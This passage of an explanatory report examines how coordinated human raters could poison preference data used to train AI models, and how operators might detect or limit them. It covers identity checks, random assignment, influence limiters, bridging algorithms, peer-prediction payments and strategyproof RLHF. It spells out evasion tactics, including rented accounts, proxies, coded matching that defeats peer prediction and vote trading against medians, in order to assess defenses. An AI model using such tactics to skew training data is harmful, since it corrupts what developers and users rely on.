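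Timing needs the same caution, because hundreds of honest raters may work through a new batch of comparisons on the day a company releases it, which would make CopyCatch's one-week window useless. Finer timing could reveal more, since someone who works ten accounts by hand has to switch between them, and raters who copy have to wait for the person who reads the answers.

### Payments, devices and addresses

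Labeling companies have information about accounts that outside researchers studying reviews rarely see. Mukherjee and colleagues expected that reviewers' network addresses would make their method more accurate, but only the sites held them. Each signal has its own weaknesses when the accounts belong to paid raters:

| Signal that accounts share | What it could reveal | How a ring could avoid it | Honest raters who would match |
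|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | One person collecting several fees | Rent accounts from owners who receive the pay and pass on a share | Couples with a joint bank account |
| Device | One person working several accounts | Use a separate device for each account | Families or offices with shared computers |
| Network address | Several accounts in one place | Use a different residential proxy for each account | Households, offices and universities |
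| Joining date | Accounts that someone opened in bulk | Buy older accounts | People hired in the same recruitment drive |

The last signal has already been used on social networks. *Detecting and Mitigating the Effect of Manipulated Reputation on Online Social Networks* (Aggarwal, 2016) cites a method that detects manipulated follower counts and ratings from unusual patterns in when the accounts joined.

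A ring that knows which signals a company uses can adapt. In *Man vs. Machine* (2014), programs identified paid manipulators on the Chinese social network Weibo with 95% to 99% accuracy, but could become much less reliable when the manipulators changed their behavior.

Combining signals makes avoidance harder and can also clear some honest people. Hooi and colleagues note that FRAUDAR can take in information such as network addresses. One way to do this would be to replace the products with the things that accounts share, and draw a line whenever an account uses one of them. In these hypothetical groups, the last column uses FRAUDAR's weights:

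| Group | Lines | Accounts and shared things | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple sharing one address and one bank account | 4 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 200 raters in an office with one address | 200 | 201 | 0.19 |
| A ring of 30 accounts that all use the same three addresses | 90 | 33 | 0.77 |
| 200 raters in an office, each using five of its 20 computers | 1,000 | 220 | 1.13 |

The method correctly ranks the ring above the couple and the first office, but it ranks the second office highest, where nobody has done anything wrong. A company that banned accounts on this evidence alone could dismiss 200 honest people and keep the ring. To avoid this, it would need to know which raters work in shared offices, and raters who fear a ban may not want to say.

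Rented accounts are hard to link by payment details because the pay goes to many different owners. Matching devices may work better if one person operates several of the accounts. If Mugo was right that Outlier did not use the proxies to identify the 40 accounts it blocked, the company had some other way of connecting or recognizing them.

An operator can also use a shared device or address to decide whose answers to compare. If thirty MultiPref accounts copied a tenth of their answers, their agreement would rise from 65% to about 68.5%, which is probably enough to notice across the roughly 1,000 times that two of them would judge the same pair. If they coordinated only on the 1% of pairs that involved one software library, the change would still be too small to detect. If thirty activists agreed on a rule in a chat group but each had their own phone, home and bank account, the operator would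 have no shared device or address to start from.

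## Identity checks, task assignment and payment rules

An operator who can't identify a group of colluding raters can still limit what the group gains by making accounts harder to obtain, deciding who judges which pairs, or changing how much a vote counts and how much the rater is paid for it.

### Telling accounts apart without an authority

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how a computer on a network could know that the other participants were separate machines when all it receives from them is messages. If no trusted body vouches for them, the computer can only set tasks that one machine could not do on behalf of several. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

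- A participant with ten times the minimum resources can pass as ten participants.
- If the tests take place at different times, one participant can pass as any number, because it can reuse the same resources for each test.
- If a newcomer needs $q$ existing members to vouch for it, a group of $q$ false members can admit as many more as it likes.
- If honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest participant can gain several identities. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, it can gain 100.

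Without an authority, a system could therefore tell identities apart only if participants had nearly equal resources and all identities were tested at once. Douceur considered both conditions unrealistic in a large system.

Because a labeling company is a central authority, the result doesn't prevent it from verifying that each account belongs to a different person. But the result does show that some common checks can't verify this. Someone who passes an entrance quiz forty times, once for each of his accounts, shows only that he can pass the quiz. Requiring all forty accounts to join a live session at the same time would expose him, but it wouldn't expose an organizer with forty helpers.

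Some systems implicitly rely on an outside authority. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X in which users write and rate corrections to posts, requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, so X relies on phone companies to make extra identities expensive. These identities are still not very expensive. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of keeping an eligible account at about $3 a month.

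### What identity checks add and cost

It is harder to get several government IDs than several phone numbers. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and costly. The authority issuing identities also has to find and cancel stolen ones.

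Even a perfect identity check at registration shows only who owns an account, not who will be working on it a week later, and people who rent accounts exploit this. Repeating the check during work makes renting harder because the owner has to be available to show their face each time, though an owner who receives half the earnings may be willing to do that.

Workers also object to repeated checks. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) alleges that Outlier, which has more than 900,000 workers, forces them through "invasive biometric verification" before they can earn money. Workers have to send identity documents and a video of their face to the company Persona, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints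 Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The complaints also allege that Outlier repeated the checks without explaining why, and that up to 19 trackers followed people as they worked.

Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. The company said that it discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that verification and monitoring protect against fraud (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). As of early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing. Workers can refuse Outlier's separate screen monitoring, which captures an image about once a minute, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

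The dispute is partly about how much checking is proportionate. Repeated face checks would seriously hinder one person running ten accounts, but they do nothing to stop genuine account holders from colluding, however much data the company collects.

### Random assignment

Random assignment stops a ring from gathering on the few pairs it cares about, but leaves it with its share of the pool.

Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, calculated how much random assignment would add to the cost of attacking it. Ten extra ratings can be enough to get some notes shown. If anyone can rate any note, those ratings cost about $30 for ten accounts and 50 cents for the time. If only a random 1% of users could rate each note, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for each usable rating, which would cost $3,000 for all ten. The $3,000 figure comes from their cost formula, not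 from a trial.

X adopted a milder version in which everyone can still rate any note, but X also calculates a second score from only the ratings it asked for. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note. A labeling company that lets raters pick their tasks could similarly assign a random sample of the same pairs to other raters and compare the labels.

Random assignment is less protective if raters can decline tasks. Suppose a ring has 20% of the accounts and always accepts pairs on its topic, but honest raters find the topic tedious and decline four out of five. The platform offers each pair to random raters until one accepts. The ring then labels

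$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 56\%$$

of the topic, which is a majority even though every offer was random.

### Limits on meetings and on each account's share

An operator can also limit how often the same two raters judge the same pair. On a five-rater panel, a ring needs three seats, and filling them uses up three meetings between members: A with B, A with C, and B with C. If any two raters may meet at most $\lambda$ times, a ring of $k$ accounts can win a majority on at most

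$$\frac{\lambda\,k(k-1)}{6}$$

panels. Suppose 1,000 raters judge 100,000 pairs in panels of five, with 500 votes each. Six accounts that could choose their tasks would have enough votes to win 1,000 panels. With a limit of three meetings, a ring would need at least 46 accounts.

In this example, the limit can't go below three meetings per pair of raters, because the panels involve a million meetings and the pool contains only 499,500 possible pairs. On a specialist topic, the limit would be useless. If twelve qualified people judge 1,500 comparisons in panels of five, any two of them would meet about 227 times on average, and a ring of eight could hold a majority on every panel without breaking a limit of that size.

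Capping how many labels an account can give on one topic has a similar strength and weakness. With one rater per pair, reversing a topic with 1,500 pairs takes 751 wrong labels. Two accounts could supply these if each gave 500 labels, while a cap of 30 per account would raise the number of accounts needed to 26. But under the same cap, twelve specialists could label only 360 of the 1,500 pairs, so the operator would have to find more specialists or accept less data.

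X uses a softer cap. It recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low needs more ratings. Selvam and colleagues expect this to matter most when attackers reuse the same accounts on many notes, because those accounts eventually become active enough to be excluded.

### Influence that an account has to earn

Caps restrict careful raters as much as bad ones. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), Resnick and Sami describe an alternative they published in 2007, the influence limiter. Under this system, every account starts with almost no influence and gains more as it proves useful.

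The influence limiter is designed for systems that predict what a user will like. Each new rating moves the prediction, and when the user later rates the item, the system can measure whether that move reduced or increased the error. The limiter shrinks each account's next move so that the most damage the move could do is no greater than the good the account has done so far, plus a small allowance. With an allowance of $c/n$ per account, an attacker with $n$ accounts can do at most $c$ net damage in total, no matter how few of the other raters are honest.

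For preference pairs, the operator's own judgement could replace the user's later rating. Suppose the system gives each of two answers a 50% chance of being better, and a vote with full influence would raise one of them to 80%. Measured as the squared distance from the truth, the error falls by 0.21 if that vote is correct and rises by 0.39 if it is wrong. With $c = 1$ and $n = 100$, a new account has an allowance of 0.01 and can move the prediction only to about 51%. If the vote is correct, the allowance nearly doubles, and after six correct votes in a row on such pairs the account has full influence.

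Protecting against 10,000 accounts instead of 100 requires an allowance a hundred times smaller, and the same honest rater then needs 13 correct votes. Resnick and Sami prove that any system that withstands $n$ accounts must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows with $\log(n/c)$. If attackers can create unlimited accounts, the system has to ignore everyone. An influence limiter therefore works better with identity checks that keep $n$ small.

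The limiter also gives little credit for copying an earlier vote. If one vote has already raised the prediction to 80%, a second vote of the same strength raises it to 94%. The account that cast the second vote gains only 0.04 if the answer is right and loses 0.25 if it is wrong.

The guarantee covers only net damage, so an account can label most pairs well and use the credit it earns to mislabel the pairs it targets. At full influence, an account with 500 labels could be right on 325 pairs and wrong on 175, and its gains and losses would cancel. The accounts promoting insecure code on 1% of pairs would never come near their limit. The operator also has to judge enough pairs personally to measure which accounts were useful, and can't give credit for labels on the other pairs.

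*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes. This would protect an honest minority that a single measure of usefulness might silence. But the protocol is for users who each decide whom to deal with. A developer training one model for everybody still has to choose between the groups.

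### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes doesn't simply publish the notes that get the most votes. It uses a bridging algorithm, which looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. The algorithm models the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The average rating is $\mu$, and $i_u$ is how generous the user is. The algorithm infers the viewpoints of the user and the note, $f_u$ and $f_n$, from the pattern of ratings, and they mostly reflect political leaning. The note's helpfulness, $i_n$, is what remains after accounting for these terms, and X generally shows a note only if $i_n$ is above 0.40.

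Once the users' viewpoints are known, scoring a note amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis, and reading off the height at zero. Suppose 90 users with a viewpoint of 0.5 rate a note helpful (1) and 10 with a viewpoint of −0.5 rate it unhelpful (0). The average rating is 0.9, but the line passes through 0.5 at the center, and adding votes from the larger group wouldn't change that, even if it had 900 members. If both groups rate the note helpful, the line is flat at 1. The real algorithm also subtracts average generosity and shrinks its estimates towards zero, but the principle is the same.

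A ring can get around this by pretending to hold different views. The algorithm estimates an account's viewpoint only from its past ratings, so Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would. A small model, trained on X's public data, predicted those ratings from each note's text. The accounts' estimated viewpoints ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. They could then all rate the same note helpful, and the algorithm would count this as agreement across the political divide.

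In X's real data, fewer than ten such ratings would have pushed as many as 10.7% of notes with below-average scores over the threshold. That figure assumes attackers can obtain any viewpoint from −1 to 1. It falls to 7.0% within the range that the simulated accounts reached. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, but accounts spread across both sides easily meet that condition. X's detector for accounts that keep rating the same notes is probably a greater obstacle to a ring that attacks repeatedly.

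Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the opposite aim, keeping good notes hidden. They ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 users. When about 12% of users consistently marked down every note that deserved to appear, the algorithm published no helpful notes. These users did not coordinate, but they all applied the same rule, so their wrong ratings fell on the same notes and didn't cancel out. The algorithm removes users who often disagree with the final result, and this worked until there were enough bad users to change that result. Truong and colleagues also found that a minority of 5% to 20% could suppress helpful notes selectively by marking down only those with a particular bias.

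Even without any bad users, the simulated algorithm left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in every realistic setting Truong and colleagues tried, compared with 1.3% when every user rated every note. Preference data are even sparser. X requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, which means at least eight ratings per note, twice as many as MultiPref has per pair.

Bridging also protects only against rings that share a viewpoint. Thirty accounts that promote insecure code can answer political questions in thirty different ways without any planning, either sincerely or at random. When they all prefer the insecure program, their agreement looks like the kind of consensus that bridging rewards.

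### Paying raters for matching each other

A ring of raters that only wants money might stop colluding if honest work paid better. Operators can't check most answers, so researchers have designed payments that depend on how a rater's answers compare with other raters' answers, an approach called peer prediction. Paying two raters whenever their answers match works poorly, because both can always choose the first option and get paid every time.

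Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, use a better rule, which Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013. It compares two raters on one pair that both have judged, and also looks at other pairs that only one of them has judged. If $p_i$ is the share of those other pairs on which rater $i$ chose the first answer, the bonus for rater $i$ is

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{same choice on the shared pair}] - \big[p_i\,p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)\big]$$

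The first term is 1 if the two raters match and 0 if they don't. The bracket is how often their choices would match if they were judging unrelated pairs. The rule therefore pays only for agreement that depends on what is in the pair. The table assumes that the first answer is better half of the time:

| What the two raters do | Match on the shared pair | Match on unrelated pairs | Average bonus |
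|---|---|---|---|
| Read separately, each right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always choose the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss separate coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Read separately, then both reverse their choice | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Follow a code for each pair | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Both submit one person's reading | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Constant answers now earn nothing. Liu and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, careful work and honest reporting give every worker the best outcome among the stable patterns of behavior they consider. Only the pattern in which everybody reverses their answers does equally well. Workers in their model differ in how much they dislike effort but not in skill. The patterns they list include constant answers, low effort and reversed answers, but not a code that changes from pair to pair.

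Such a code is easy to invent. For example, members could always choose the answer whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. Their choices would vary from pair to pair, as honest raters' choices do, but members would always match each other. They would earn nearly three times the bonus that honest raters earn, without judging the answers.

How well this works depends on who else judges the pair. A member who follows the code earns 0.50 when compared with another member and nothing, on average, when compared with an honest rater. Honest work earns 0.18 against honest raters and nothing against the code. If a share $s$ of the possible partners belong to the ring, the code pays better when

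$$0.50\,s > 0.18\,(1-s)$$

which means when $s$ is above about 26%. If honest raters are right only 70% of the time, the threshold falls to about 14%. These are the same limits as for the spectral method of Parisi and colleagues, because both methods weigh honest raters' agreement with each other against the ring's. Random assignment therefore makes the payment rule more effective by keeping $s$ close to the ring's share of the pool. The thresholds are a little generous to the operator, since following a code also saves the effort of reading.

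Sharing one honest reading is harder to discourage. If one member of a ring reads each pair and the others copy the answer, members earn 0.50 when compared with each other and the usual 0.18 when compared with outsiders. Copying therefore never pays less than honest work, however small the ring, and it takes less time.

In 2007, Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings treated the design of collusion-resistant payments as an optimization problem. The operator lists the ways raters might coordinate and searches for the cheapest payments that still make honesty the better option, often by comparing each report with several others instead of one. The operator must know how likely each possible observation by one honest rater is, given what another observed. This is plausible when many customers rate the same hotel, but harder for a preference dataset, which has thousands of different pairs with a few votes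 each.

Dong, Li and Wang (2021), in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, argue that an operator can't detect collusion from the answers alone if everybody takes part. They define collusion as a group replacing its honest answers with others that leave every member better off. They propose occasionally paying for true labels from an expensive source, such as a trusted expert, and using a learning algorithm to decide when the expense is worthwhile. The algorithm's training emphasizes sudden changes in raters' apparent accuracy, which may indicate that a group has started to coordinate.

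These checks can be fairly rare if the bonuses and penalties are large enough. Suppose a right answer on a checked pair earns a bonus of 10 and a wrong one costs 10. Someone who is right 80% of the time gains 6 per check on average, while someone following the alphabetical code gains nothing on average. Checking one pair in twelve would then cancel the code's advantage of 0.50, even if every other rater followed it. Raters who copy an honest reading would also be right 80% of the time, so they would do as well on the checks as anyone.

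### Raters whose reward is the model itself

A bonus of any size may be irrelevant to someone who wants to change the model. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who care only about how the trained model behaves, and ask whether a training method can leave them with no reason to lie. They call a method strategyproof if, for every rater $i$,

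$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat{\pi}(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat{\pi}(\tilde{D}_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

Here $J_i$ is how much rater $i$ values the trained model $\hat{\pi}$. The labels $D_i^*$ follow the rater's real preferences, and $\tilde{D}_i$ follow any false preferences the rater might report instead. The other raters' labels, $D_{-i}$, can take any values, but they are the same on both sides.

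Methods that add up people's preferences fail this test. Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both qualities, and answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against ¾. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's total falls to ½ and B wins. The lie raises the first rater's benefit from ½ to ¾.

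Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, one that prevents all such lies, achieves in the worst case at most $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit, where $k$ is the number of raters. With ten raters, that is at most a tenth. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. With three or more options, a voting rule that nobody can exploit by lying must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. A model that follows only one rater may be worthless to all the others.

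They avoid this result by assuming that the model can change each quality of its answers independently. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality, takes the median across raters, and trains a model that does well even if the estimates are somewhat off. A few extreme values usually have little effect on a median. If five raters put values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on brevity, both the average and the median are 3. If the last rater claims 100 instead, the average rises to 22 but the median stays at 3.

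Because the method has to estimate values from a limited number of labels, it only approximately removes the incentive to lie. With $d$ qualities and $n$ labels from each rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The loss in quality has an upper bound of roughly

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

before constants and a factor for how well the labels cover the possible answers. Adding raters shrinks the first part but increases the second. An operator who went from 10 raters to 40 would need 16 times as many labels from each of them to keep the second part from growing. The factor of $k$ remains even if all the raters want the same thing.

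The definition lets one rater lie while everybody else's labels stay fixed, and none of the theorems that Kleine Buening and colleagues state covers a group that lies together. Such a group can gain. Suppose the model can either promote each of two products or steer people away from it, and it promotes a product when the median value is positive. Raters A and B each have a stake in one of the products:

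| Rater | Value of promoting product 1 | Value of promoting product 2 | Benefit if all are honest | Benefit if A and B collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| D | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| E | −2 | −2 | 4 | −4 |
| Total | | | 2 | −2 |

If everyone is honest, both medians are −1 and the model promotes neither product. If A and B both claim a value of 3 for both products, both medians rise to 1 and the model promotes both. A and B each gain 4, and the total benefit falls from 2 to −2. If A lied alone, the model would promote only B's product, and A's benefit would drop from −2 to −4. Neither has a reason to lie alone, which is all the definition requires, but two of the five raters can still control the result by trading votes.

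The definition also counts accounts, not people. Someone who secretly held three of the five accounts could set every median without needing a partner.
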